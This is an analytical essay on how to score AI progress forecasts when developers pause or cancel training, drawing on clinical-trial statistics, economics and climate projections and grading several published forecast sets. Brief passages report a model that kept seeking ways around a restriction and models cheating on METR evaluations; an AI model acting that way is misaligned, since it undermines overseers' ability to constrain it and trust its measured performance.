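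Anthropic's delay has an even smaller effect in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day waiting period would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The model rests on many uncertain assumptions, but its results are a good reason not to subtract six weeks from every date just because pretraining started six weeks late.

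Outsiders can't check Anthropic's dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November schedule or will see when pretraining begins. It accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already told investors in its October prospectus of a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

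### The case for scoring what happened

A ministry planning its cyber defences needs to know what attackers will be able to do next year, and a student choosing a career needs to know which jobs AI will be doing. A pause by developers could affect both, so a forecast that assumes no pause is of little use to them unless they also know how likely a pause is.

Suppose an employer should start retraining staff if the chance of a milestone is above 50 percent. Two forecasters both put that chance at 70 percent without a pause and 20 percent with one. The first thinks a pause has a 10 percent chance of happening, which makes the overall chance of the milestone 65 percent, so the employer should start. The second puts the chance of a pause at 60 percent, which lowers the overall chance to 40 percent, so the employer should wait. The forecasters agree about the technology, but their different estimates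 of the chance of a pause lead to opposite decisions.

The pauses of 2026 were also partly foreseeable. Both companies' earlier safety rules had provided for stopping work on a dangerous model, although Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February. A forecaster who expected very strong cyber abilities by 2026 therefore had reason to expect interruptions too. Leaving them out was a forecasting error, and forecasters may repeat it if they aren't marked down for it.

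Most public forecasting already treats a pause like any other obstacle, such as a shortage of chips. The LEAP survey and Metaculus mostly ask what will happen, so a judge only has to establish whether the event took place.

### The case for scoring only the technical claim

A researcher who studies how AI models improve has no special insight into what a chief executive will do after a security breach. Predicting technical progress and predicting company decisions are separate skills, and a single score mixes them. If the researcher's forecast fails because a company stopped training, we can't tell from the failure whether they understood the technology. Revising their estimate of technical progress in response would make their next forecast worse.

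Governments also need forecasts that leave out their own decisions. A legislator considering a mandatory pause wants to know how soon a capability would arrive without one. An unconditional forecast doesn't show this, because it already factors in the chance of a pause. A forecast may also influence its own outcome, since an early warning can change that chance.

The AI Futures Project now states its forecasts on the condition that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, for instance without government intervention to slow it down. It considers this more informative than guessing how much slowing there will be. Its earlier written materials implied that the dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had explicitly excluded them, so nobody can say for certain how those older forecasts should be scored after a pause.

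A pause can also make scores unfair between forecasters. If a pause keeps AI from reaching the milestone, a sceptic who thinks AI can't reach it at all will get an excellent score, even though the pause left the sceptic's theory untested.

### One forecast, several scores

Take the employer's first forecaster again. The 65 percent is an average over the two possibilities, weighted by how likely each is.

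0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65

A pause then occurs, and the milestone does not arrive by the deadline.

| Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The milestone arrives: 65% | No | 0.4225 |
| The milestone arrives if there is a pause: 20% | No | 0.04 |
| There is a pause: 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| The milestone arrives if there is no pause: 70% | Condition failed | No score |

A reader who relied on the 65 percent should care about the score of 0.4225, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50 percent. The 0.04 is a good score for the claim that a pause would probably prevent the milestone. The 0.81, for giving a pause a 10 percent chance, shows where the forecast went wrong, though even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will get this score on one in ten such predictions. The forecast's central claim, that AI would probably reach the milestone if training continued, has no score because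 training was paused.

Under the log score, the forecaster's loss can be split exactly into a policy part and a technical part. The forecaster gave a probability of 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 percent, to what happened, a pause and no milestone.

−ln(0.08) = −ln(0.1) − ln(0.8)

2.53 = 2.30 + 0.22 (rounded)

The pause forecast accounted for 91 percent of the loss. Brier scores can't be added up this way. The division also applies only to a forecast of both events together, so the forecaster has to publish the separate probabilities, which can't be recovered from the 65 percent alone.

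Adding two more forecasters shows what the overall score can hide.

| Forecaster | Milestone without a pause | Milestone with a pause | Pause | Milestone overall | Overall Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 20% | 10% | 65% | 0.4225 |
| Expects a pause | 70% | 20% | 60% | 40% | 0.16 |
| Technical sceptic | 10% | 5% | 10% | 9.5% | 0.009 |

The sceptic has the best overall score by a wide margin, despite having been just as wrong about the pause as the original forecaster. The two disagreed about how likely the predicted outcome was without a pause. The original forecaster said 70 percent and the sceptic said 10, and the evidence doesn't settle which was the better estimate. The second forecaster deserves credit for foreseeing the pause but ranks well behind the sceptic. Readers who relied on a league table of overall scores would therefore go to the sceptic for advice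 about technology.

Whether a forecaster should lose marks depends on what they claimed. A forecast of 65 percent for "by the deadline" should be scored at 0.4225. A forecast of 70 percent "if nobody pauses training" should get neither a penalty nor credit, because the pause left it untested. If a forecaster published 70 percent and never mentioned pauses, it seems right to score that as a forecast of what would happen, at 0.49, because most readers will have understood it that way.

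### How medicine handles an interrupted trial

Medical researchers face a similar choice when patients in a drug trial stop taking the drug, switch to another or die. ICH E9(R1), a 2019 international guideline on the statistics of clinical trials, calls these "intercurrent events". It describes five strategies for dealing with them, each of which answers a different question, and says researchers should choose among them when they plan the trial, before they see the results.

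The first strategy, called treatment policy, uses the patient's final result whatever happened along the way. It measures how well prescribing the drug works in real patients, some of whom will stop taking it. The equivalent for AI forecasts is the unconditional score. According to the guideline, the strategy fails for events such as death, after which there is nothing left to measure. A developer's pause is usually less final, since the milestone can still be reached afterwards.

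AI Futures uses a hypothetical strategy, which estimates what the result would have been without the interruption. Under the guideline, researchers should describe the imagined scenario precisely, because some scenarios are of much more practical interest than others. "As fast as is technically feasible" is vague by this standard, because it could mean only that developers skip a pause, or that they also drop the routine security work that slows them down.

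A composite strategy makes the interruption part of the outcome. In a heart trial, for example, researchers may count a death from any cause as a treatment failure. A forecasting question could likewise require the milestone to arrive without a prior pause, so that a pause counts as a No. Such a question is easy to judge, but a No is harder to interpret because it may reflect weak technology or a cautious company.

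The while-on-treatment strategy counts only what happened before the interruption. An evaluator would take the result as of the date training stopped and compare it with the probability the forecaster had given for that date. This avoids guessing what would have happened without the pause, but it leaves the forecast for later dates unscored.

The principal stratum strategy limits the analysis to patients who would have had (or avoided) the interruption whichever treatment they received. The nearest match in AI is a developer that would have kept training whether or not its model turned out to be dangerous. We can't identify such developers just by whether they paused, because some of those that didn't pause would have done so if their models had been more capable.

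The next table applies the five strategies to the original forecaster. It assumes a one-year forecast window, a pause after six months, and a milestone that has the same chance of arriving each month until it arrives.

| Strategy | Forecast to score | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | 65%, milestone by the deadline | No | 0.42 |
| Hypothetical | 70%, milestone if nobody pauses | Unknown | 0.09 or 0.49 |
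| Composite | 63%, milestone with no pause | No | 0.40 |
| While on treatment | 45%, milestone within six months of training | No | 0.20 |
| Principal stratum | Depends on which developers would never pause | Unknown | None |

The same forecaster can look poor, average or good depending on the evaluator's strategy. An evaluator who picks one after seeing the result can therefore choose the verdict, which is the main reason to adopt medicine's practice of picking the strategy in advance.

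### Pauses and cancellations as competing risks

In survival analysis, a competing risk is an event that prevents the event of interest from happening. For example, a patient who dies of a heart attack can no longer die of cancer. Similarly, OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is a competing risk for a question about when that model will go on sale.

Let a be the monthly rate at which the milestone arrives and c the rate at which a cancellation rules it out, both constant. The chance that the milestone arrives within t months is

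a / (a + c) × (1 − e^(−(a + c)t))

With a = 0.1 and c = 0.05, this probability is 56 percent over a year. There is a 28 percent chance that a cancellation comes first and a 17 percent chance that neither happens. An analyst who treated cancelled models as if they might still arrive later would get 1 − e^(−0.1 × 12), or 70 percent. That is how often the milestone would arrive within a year if nobody could cancel a model, provided cancellations are unrelated to how close the model was to the milestone.

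A pause is milder because training can resume. In this simple model, it only reduces the year's training time. A milestone with a 70 percent chance over twelve months of training would still have a 69 percent chance if the developer lost 11 days, and a 65 or 66 percent chance if it lost six weeks. Training would have to stop for nearly ten months to bring the chance down to 20 percent, as in the worked example.

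None of the 2026 interruptions came close to that. The AI industry's pauses so far could have made a milestone just miss a deadline it would otherwise have narrowly met, but they can't explain why an event expected within a year still shows no sign of happening.

### Interest rates and emissions

Central banks often forecast inflation on the assumption that interest rates will follow a set path, such as staying where they are. If a bank's staff expect rates to rise but assume they won't, their forecasts will tend to be higher than actual inflation. An ordinary test of forecasting skill would count this as a fault, because the errors could have been predicted from information available at the time.

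In 2008 the economists Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright developed tests for conditional forecasts that allow for the gap between the assumed policy and the actual one, and applied them to forecasts by US Federal Reserve staff. Suppose a central bank forecasts inflation of 2 percent if its interest rate stays at 3 percent. It then raises the rate to 4 percent, and inflation turns out to be 1.8 percent, so the forecast looks 0.2 points too high. But if each extra point of interest lowers inflation by 0.3 points, the forecast for the actual rate would have been 1.7 percent, which is 0.1 points too low.

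If developers keep slowing down, AI Futures' dates could similarly turn out too early on average without the group having made a mistake. But a correction for those slowdowns can only be as accurate as the estimate of their effect. Economists still disagree about the effect of interest rates despite decades of data, and the evidence on AI pauses is limited to a handful of cases and a model that converts a six-week pause into a delay of two or three days.

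Climate scientists have gone further and rescored old projections using the actual causes of warming. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues examined 17 projections of global temperature that other researchers had published between 1970 and 2007. They first compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, and found ten consistent with them.

Hausfather and colleagues then separated two possible sources of error. A projection can be wrong because the climate model responds too strongly or too weakly to greenhouse gases, or because its authors misjudged how much gas people would emit. Greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and other influences change the Earth's energy balance, and scientists call this change "forcing". The researchers calculated how much warming each model produced per unit of forcing, and compared this with the observed warming per unit of estimated real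 forcing. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

The best-known case is a 1988 projection by James Hansen's group at NASA. Its middle scenario predicted about 50 percent more warming than occurred, mostly because it assumed too much forcing. For instance, the group did not foresee how far an international treaty would cut emissions of the gases that damage the ozone layer. The projected warming per unit of forcing agreed with observations, so the group was right on that measure and wrong about total warming. A person planning sea defences in 1988 would have needed to know the total warming.

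A comparable calculation for AI would divide the capability gained by the amount of training that took place. Suppose a forecaster predicts a gain of 15 points on Epoch's index over twelve months of training, or 1.25 points a month, and the actual gain is 12 points, 20 percent below the forecast. If developers lost two months to pauses, the gain per month of training was 1.2 points, only 4 percent below the forecast, so the technical claim was nearly right. If they lost 11 days, the gain per month was 1.03 points, and the technical claim was still off by 18 percent.

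Months of training are a crude measure because developers can shift computing power to other models, as OpenAI did. Computing power would be a better measure, but developers publish little about how much they use. Some AI forecasters prefer "effective compute", which also counts improvements in methods. Using it would make the test partly circular, because researchers infer those improvements from how capable the models have become. Climate scientists can estimate forcing from gas concentrations without looking at the temperature. Even with that advantage, three of the 17 projections failed the second comparison. Adjusting for policy is much more useful when some forecasts can still fail the adjusted test.

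### If the condition never holds

A conditional forecast gets no score when its condition fails. If developers slow down every year, a forecaster who always assumes full speed can never be marked wrong, and readers have no record by which to judge years of forecasts. The condition in AI Futures' forecast may already have failed in the strict sense, since OpenAI has acknowledged delaying research for safety and Anthropic has postponed a training run.

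Forecasters also have little reason to think carefully about a case they expect never to be scored. In 2011 Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues studied markets that predict the results of several possible decisions, only one of which will be taken. They showed that traders have good incentives if every option has some chance of being chosen at random, and if the score for the chosen option is divided by its chance of being chosen. To meet these conditions, an AI developer would sometimes have to decide at random whether to pause, which none is likely to do.

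A less drastic remedy is for the forecaster to choose a condition that often holds, such as "no developer stops frontier training for more than 60 days", which would have held through the interruptions that ended in 2026. They can also give one probability for short pauses and another for long ones, so that there is something to score whatever happens. Shorter forecast windows help too, because fewer of them contain a pause. However, if developers mostly pause when progress is fast, the pauses are another case of informative censoring, and even an accurate forecaster of technical progress may look too optimistic.

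### If every miss has an excuse

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected political predictions from 284 experts over about two decades, found that many had an explanation when they were wrong. They said that the conditions for their prediction had not been met, an outside shock had intervened, the event had almost happened, or it would still happen later. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reports that experts whose predictions had failed used these defences much more than those who had been right. The worst forecasters, who tended to explain the world through one big idea, used them most.

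The claim "It would have happened without the pause" combines several of these defences, and it is hard to dismiss because it can be true. Tetlock tested how much such claims could improve his experts' scores by giving them partial credit for near misses. The gap between the groups narrowed, but the weaker forecasters still scored lower. A scoring system can therefore allow some excuses and still distinguish better forecasters from worse ones, as long as everyone gets them on the same terms.

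An AI forecaster can make a pause a credible excuse for a missed date by stating beforehand how much delay a pause would cause. "Each month without frontier training moves my date back by one month at most" is a claim that could be proved wrong. If the forecaster had predicted a milestone by September 30 and it arrived on October 8, OpenAI's 11-day pause might account for the delay. If it arrived the following March, the pause would account for less than a tenth of the delay. Somebody other than the forecaster should decide whether frontier training had in fact stopped.

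The same test has to apply to forecasts that came true. Suppose a sceptic predicted that a milestone would not arrive, and a long pause then intervened. To take credit for the result, the sceptic also has to claim that the milestone would not have arrived without the pause. Tetlock's experts rarely questioned their successes in this way. An evaluator who discounts an optimist's miss because of a pause has to discount the sceptic's hit by as much.

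### If capability causes the pause

A pause is evidence that a model is capable, because developers don't pause at random. OpenAI links its August slowdown to evidence about Astra's cyber abilities and to "rapid progress" in its internal research. In July, it had described a new model that often kept looking for ways around a restriction where earlier models would have stopped. A forecast of "20 percent if there is a pause" is therefore the chance of the milestone in the kind of world where developers pause, which can differ greatly from the effect of pausing.

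Suppose progress is either fast or slow, with equal probability, and developers pause mostly when it is fast.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that developers pause | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of the milestone without a pause | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of the milestone with a pause | 60% | 10% |

A pause lowers the chance of the milestone by 30 points when progress is fast and by 20 when it is slow. A government that imposed a pause regardless of progress would cut the chance from 60 to 35 percent. But eight out of nine pauses happen when progress is fast, so the milestone arrives in 54 percent of cases with a pause and 53 percent of cases without one. Someone who read these two conditional forecasts as the effect of a policy would wrongly conclude that pausing does nothing.

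The 54 percent is still a correct forecast that an evaluator can score, but it doesn't answer the government's question. To answer it, forecasters need to estimate the milestone's chance under a pause unrelated to the model's ability, such as one caused by a power failure or a court order over copyright. Such pauses may be rare, so evaluators will seldom be able to score the estimate. Another option is to state how capable the models are when the pause begins and compare only cases at that level. Anthropic's delay might be somewhat closer to a neutral test than OpenAI's restriction of Astra, because no incident prompted the delay, but Anthropic still imposed it with a more capable generation of models in mind.

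Economists face the same problem with interest rates. Central banks raise rates when they expect inflation, so high rates and high inflation often appear together even though high rates push inflation down. Faust and Wright's method can't avoid this problem, because when a bank departs from the rate path assumed in the forecast, it is usually responding to news about the economy.

Because capability and pauses are linked, it is also harder to treat developers' choices as separate from the technology. One of AI Futures' forecasters thinks alignment problems could plausibly delay the "automated coder", defined as an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. An AI that ignores its instructions may not be useful enough to meet that definition, however well it programs. If a company pauses training because it can't keep the model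 to what it is authorised to do, the model misses the milestone for a technical reason, and a forecaster who expected the milestone to be met on time should lose marks for the technical claim as well.

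## How well have published AI forecasts done?

Four large sets of AI forecasts have reached their target dates, at least in part: a 2022 tournament, AI Digest's survey for 2025, the AI 2027 scenario, and the LEAP panel. Evaluators judge them mostly by scores that a developer or an outside tester chose to publish.

Unless it was inflated, the best published score on a benchmark is a lower limit on what the best existing model could have scored. Hidden results can therefore only increase the error of a forecast that was below the published score, while an unpublished model might have matched a forecast that was above it. Allowing for unpublished results hurts the record of people who expected slow progress more than that of people who expected fast progress. This applies only to forecasts of what AI can do. The published score is enough to judge a forecast of what developers would publish.

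### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded the 169 participants for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons.

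The table shows the probabilities that two groups of participants gave to what AI went on to achieve.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
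| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat each group's probability as a single forecast, the average log score is 1.55 for the experts and 2.60 for the superforecasters (lower is better). These scores are equivalent to giving each outcome that occurred a probability of about 21 percent for the experts and 7 percent for the superforecasters. Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters did clearly worse. But the same advances in language models lie behind all four results, so the errors aren't independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the four questions would provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones.

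Across all the resolved questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts were in their own fields. They seem to have made up for weaker forecasts on AI with better ones on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The superforecasters were also closer on carbon capture, though both groups again expected far too much progress. The superforecasters tended to expect less change than the experts, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology. A good record across many subjects is therefore weak evidence that someone can forecast AI.

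Individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts made them much more accurate. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat trend extrapolation. These comparisons cover all 38 questions, so they don't support assuming no change in AI specifically. On the three benchmarks above, scores rose by more than most participants thought likely, so assuming no change would have been even less accurate.

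If some models had higher scores that were never published, the benchmark forecasts would look even lower by comparison. A more serious concern is that models may have seen the answers in training, since all three benchmarks had been public for years. If so, participants underestimated ability by less than they underestimated scores. This concern doesn't apply to the Olympiad, which has new problems every year. If the Olympiad question had required a publicly available system, it would have resolved later, and the forecasts would have looked somewhat better.

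Most of the tournament's questions are still open. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. If a company had AGI but kept it private, Bostrom might not know about it, and the superforecasters would get a good score even though AGI existed.

### AI Digest's survey for 2025

AI Digest recruited most of its 421 respondents through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior. About three quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030, machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The respondents were far more likely than the tournament's participants to expect rapid progress.

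| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, or 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

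The respondents did well overall, although two of the closest forecasts are less impressive than they look. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code that the model starts with and 1 matches a human expert. The result of 1.13 comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. If Gemini had averaged 1.03 on the other two, its overall score would have been exactly the median forecast:

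(5 × 1.13 + 2 × 1.03) / 7 ≈ 1.10

A score of 0.6 on each missing task would have made the overall score 0.98, and a score of 1.25 would have made it 1.16. Epoch AI points out that the result also left out Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, either of which might have done better than Gemini. The forecast may therefore have been slightly too high or too low, depending on unpublished test results.

The FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect partly by luck. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among respondents who answered before OpenAI announced o3, and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The tester also changed, because OpenAI measured o3's score of 24 percent but Epoch AI measured the final result. Epoch AI's best score for o3 was 18.7 percent. If OpenAI had measured the final result at the end of 2025, and its score had been higher than Epoch AI's by the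 same ratio, the result would have been about 52 percent and the forecast would have looked too low.

OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites, so the first and last scores come from slightly different tests. Epoch AI also raised the final result from 66.3 to 72.6 percent after publishing its analysis, which increased the median forecast's error from about 6 points to almost 13.

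The largest miss was on Cybench, where the result was 20 points above the median forecast. Many respondents thought developers would be reluctant to publish high scores on a cybersecurity test because these would attract scrutiny. Someone who correctly expected models to reach 80 percent, but thought companies would publish nothing above 60, would have entered 60. Because respondents gave only one number, the survey can't separate errors about capability from errors about what companies would publish. Epoch AI suggests that other respondents thought the tasks were hard and didn't extend the trend.

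SWE-bench Verified is the only one of the five benchmarks where the median forecast was clearly too high. It seems unlikely that an unpublished model reached the forecast 88 percent. It would have had to solve about 36 more of the 500 problems than the best published model, and all the models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark together solved only 87 percent. A more plausible explanation for the miss is that the benchmark was faulty. Epoch AI doubted this at the time because it estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the problems were bad, but OpenAI's audit two months after the deadline found faulty tests in about 16 percent.

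Respondents could also give a range that they believed had an 80 percent chance of containing the result. Between 70 and 87 percent of these ranges contained the result on the five benchmarks, but only 58 percent did for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median revenue forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even from the true figure, revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, faster than the two- to threefold growth that many respondents had assumed. Developers can't sell access to models they withhold, so any withheld models would make this growth more surprising.

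### AI 2027 and the pace multiplier

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which a fictional company fully automates programming and then develops superintelligence, all during 2027. The scenario included many numerical predictions for earlier dates. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) converts each of these into a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that the real world kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast.

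OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months.

pace = time in the scenario / time in reality = 2 / 6 ≈ 0.33

If the real world hasn't yet reached the predicted value, one can compare the gains instead. The authors had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. Assuming steady progress, the multiplier is

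(74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) ≈ 0.19

Small errors in the starting value change the multiplier a lot. If the best model had really started at 70 percent, the multiplier would be 0.30.

The scenario's prediction for time horizons can look right or badly wrong depending on which curve we use. METR's 80 percent time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model behind the scenario. But the originally published graph contained an error and showed faster growth, and the time horizon grew at only 0.66 times the pace of that curve.

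The authors estimate the overall pace at roughly 65 percent. They averaged the predictions within each category, such as computing power or revenue, and then combined the categories, which gave between 58 and 66 percent depending on the method. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The authors think this is a worse measure because seven of the predictions are about computing power. Their argument is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on weights they chose after the fact.

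The choice matters because the authors use the multiplier to adjust their dates. The scenario's year of rapid progress ends at the start of 2028, 33 months after April 2025. At a pace of 0.65, those 33 months become 51, which moves the end to mid-2029. At 0.84, they become 39, which moves it only to mid-2028.

The *State of AI Report*, a yearly review of the field, grades its own predictions. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025. The success rate is 48 percent if only full hits count and 57 percent if partial hits count as half. Neither figure measures skill, because a forecaster can raise a hit rate by making safer predictions.

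### Quantities that outsiders have to guess

*AI 2027* made some predictions that had to be graded against numbers no company publishes, such as the compute used in the largest training run. The forecasters' best guess is that by early 2026 no developer had trained a model with substantially more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but they call their uncertainty "extremely wide". If a developer had secretly completed a much larger run, a prediction that looks too high would have been right.

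Another hidden quantity is uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's research on AI software. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer to finish their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. This result led the forecasters to lower their estimate of what uplift had been when they wrote the scenario. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was then about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year, so the prediction got a very poor grade.

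Suppose the scenario predicted that uplift would rise from 1.3 to 1.6 over a year, but it actually rose from 1.1 to 1.3. The pace is 0 if progress is measured from the scenario's starting value, because uplift ended at that value. It is 0.67 if measured from the true starting value, because uplift rose by 0.2 instead of 0.3. The AI Futures Project concedes that its method "arguably" grades this prediction too harshly. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors attributes a score of 17 percent for uplift mostly to the change in the estimated level of uplift, not to slow growth.

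In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its overall estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. It had also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, which it considered old, and one about the largest Chinese company's compute, for which it had too little data. It began to estimate uplift from public and internal models separately.

Part of the improvement may therefore come from the new list. If five scores average 0.65 and one is 0.19, dropping that one raises the average to 0.77 even if the other four stay the same. An evaluator who wants to know whether AI sped up in 2026 should grade the same predictions both times.

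### New evidence from inside Anthropic

In November the AI Futures Project changed its view again. METR's study of Anthropic had found that progress was about twice as fast as before, and METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. *AI 2027* had placed that level five months later, so by this measure the scenario was too slow.

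The group's own forecasts had missed this. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a factor of at least 1.7 by November was below 4 percent under even its most aggressive model. If we accept the 1.7, that forecast has a log score above 3.2. Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

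But METR's estimate is imprecise, and METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. If it is 1.3 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.24. Greenblatt would then have been right, and there would have been less acceleration for the August model to explain.

Outsiders can't narrow this range much without the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". METR's Ajeya Cotra, who came third in AI Digest's survey, thinks the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

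Naam reaches the opposite conclusion about *AI 2027* from data that OpenAI and Google have released. He estimates that AI models succeed 80 percent of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He argues that the original scenario overestimated the length of real tasks that models can complete by more than a hundredfold. This is a good reason not to read the scenario's time horizons as a description of daily work, but a weaker reason to mark the prediction wrong, because *AI 2027* predicted horizons on METR's scale. Naam acknowledges that its authors knew real tasks might give much lower figures.

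### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

LEAP surveyed its panel in November and December 2025 about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, reaching the level expected for 2030 about five years early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* treats that score as a minimum for the 2026 result.

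According to a reader's comment under the institute's article, the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, while the median forecast amounted to about two. Before that, no model had solved more than one, although four models had together solved three different problems. The 95 percent confidence interval for five successes out of 15 is about 12 to 62 percent, so GPT-5.2's underlying success rate on such problems could be close to the 14 percent that experts had predicted.

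The forecast was still too low as a prediction of the best published score. But high forecasts have an advantage when the target is the highest score on a small, changing set of problems, because many models have a chance to score well by luck. If OpenAI had not published this result, the experts might have looked accurate for several more months.

The next test of LEAP's forecasts was the longest 80 percent time horizon by the end of 2026. The three groups' median forecasts ranged from 3 to 3.5 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. To reach the median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours, it would have to double about every seven months until the end of the year, which is close to METR's trend since 2019. Doubling every four months would bring it to 6.4 hours.

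Three days before the survey closed, METR posted a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on its page. But METR had tested the model in March, so a result close to the panel's forecast for December already existed when the survey opened.

This early result depended on Anthropic letting METR test the model and on METR publishing before a general release. Otherwise, the record would have stayed at 1.5 hours in early May and the panel's forecasts would have looked ambitious. The result also depends on the exact figure for Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon. Naam gives it as 4 hours, which would already be above all three medians.

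The final result may depend on METR's methods as much as on the models. The treatment of cheating greatly changed METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 percent horizon, so a similar choice could determine how far the LEAP medians were off. The title of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues says that such capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Naam's comparison with OpenAI's data implies an 80 percent horizon of almost nine hours for recent models, but he inferred that figure from the models' scores on capability indices, so it doesn't count if the question requires METR's own estimate.

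*AI 2027* made a very different forecast of the same quantity. A central trajectory at the scenario's speed reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. From 3.1 hours in May, the record would have to double every month and a half to get there. It is therefore very likely that this forecast was too high and that the LEAP medians were too low. However, METR's tasks could not confirm a horizon of 120 hours, so the lack of such a result would not by itself prove the scenario wrong.

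LEAP also asked when a model would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. If the task length models can handle at that success rate doubled every seven months from Mythos Preview's result in May, it would reach eight hours by early 2027. The experts' and the public's median forecasts can therefore be right only if progress slows a lot or METR's measurements stop keeping up with it.

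### Which verdicts survive

Longer delays before release could explain part of the shortfall in progress relative to the *AI 2027* scenario, but probably not all of it. From April to the end of 2025, observed progress ran at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, covering about six of its nine months. If developers were holding their best models back six weeks longer in December than in April, the true pace would have been about 78 percent. For the true pace to reach 100 percent, the delay would have had to grow by just over three months. Longer delays would not affect the predictions about company valuations.

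The LEAP forecasts proved too low even though developers interrupted some of their training during the pauses of 2026, which also strengthens the case that those forecasters expected too little. The pauses didn't affect the tournament or AI Digest's survey, whose results came in earlier.

| Forecast | Verdict from published results | If developers had better hidden results | Other reasons for doubt |
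|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, three benchmarks | Too low | Stronger | Models may have seen the questions in training |
| Tournament, Olympiad gold | Too low | Stronger | Neither system was available to the public |
| AI Digest, Cybench | Too low | Stronger | Some respondents expected developers to hide scores |
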